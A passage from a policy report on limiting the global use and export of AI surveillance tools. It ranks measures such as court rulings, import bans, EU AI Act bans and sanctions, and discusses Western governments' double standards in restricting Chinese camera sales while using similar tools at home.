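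Richer governments can also offer alternative financing. In January 2021 a US development bank agreed to lend Ecuador up to $3.5 billion, partly to repay Chinese loans, on condition that it kept Chinese companies out of its telecom networks. The deal didn't cover ECU 911, the emergency and camera network that China's CEIEC had built. Greitens found that high crime was behind the demand for Chinese policing platforms, so finance aimed at cities would have to address crime. Street lighting, detectives and working emergency lines might do that better than cameras. A subsidised Western camera network would change the supplier but leave the local police with much the same powers.

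### Ranking the measures

The measures below are ranked by the strength of the evidence that each has stopped or narrowed the use of a system. A low rank can mean that nobody has studied the measure's effect, or that the measure is too new to judge.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Courts and data protection authorities | Systems switched off in São Paulo, Como and Buenos Aires | Governments can ignore or overturn them |
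| 2 | Procurement and import bans | No new Hikvision models approved in the United States since 2022 | No effect on other countries |
| 3 | Account closures | Named projects interrupted by OpenAI | Open-weight models |
| 4 | Legislators' control of purchases | San Diego's approval law | Often too late, and legislators may approve |
| 5 | Article 5 of the AI Act | Clear bans, but no documented effect on police | Police exceptions and exports |
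| 6 | Financial sanctions and investor exclusion | SenseTime's delayed listing, Norway's sale of Cognyte | Other investors step in |
| 7 | Due-diligence law | Idemia's settlement | Ignores how customers use a product |
| 8 | Loan disclosure, the code of conduct, standards and alternative finance | Indirect cases only | Voluntary, or untested on surveillance |

Article 5 could quickly rise in the table if a regulator enforced it against a police force. It is the only measure listed that explicitly covers inferring race and political opinion, so one ruling on the police exception would matter more than more camera bans.

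### Restricting sales abroad while using the tools at home

The strongest political objection to all these measures is that the governments behind them use similar tools themselves. Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* finds that democracies as well as autocracies deploy surveillance in ways that erode human rights. Companies in democracies also sell it. Saudi Arabia has bought from Huawei, Britain's BAE and Japan's NEC, according to Feldstein, who thinks most governments deliberately avoid relying on a single supplier. Such a buyer can reasonably see an American or European campaign against Chinese cameras as an attempt to win contracts.

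Both the United States and the EU can be accused of double standards. The United States has blocked Chinese cameras, but it also announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' posts for sympathy with Hamas. In February 2026 the US Defense Department broke with Anthropic because the company wouldn't drop contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. The EU bans race classifiers at home but lets its companies sell them abroad, and it allows its own police to use emotion recognition.

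One answer to the charge of hypocrisy is that the same tool does less harm where people can challenge it. Como's residents got their cameras switched off, while Glukhin won his case and nothing changed in Moscow. This is a good reason to judge sales by the buyer's institutions, but it does little to excuse the seller's own conduct, because safeguards in democracies often work only after years of litigation. Another answer is that a harmful sale does harm even if the seller is hypocritical. This is also right, but the hypocrisy is as much a reason to tighten rules at home as to loosen them abroad.

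The objection matters in practice because other governments can more easily reject rules that look like protectionism. Rules about what a product does would be harder to dismiss than rules about Chinese companies, if they applied to everyone. The EU is closest to having such a rule. It could extend its ban on biometric categorisation to exports, which would hurt companies that already can't sell the product to most customers at home. The United States would first have to decide whether its own agencies may infer people's politics or ethnicity, because no federal law prohibits it.
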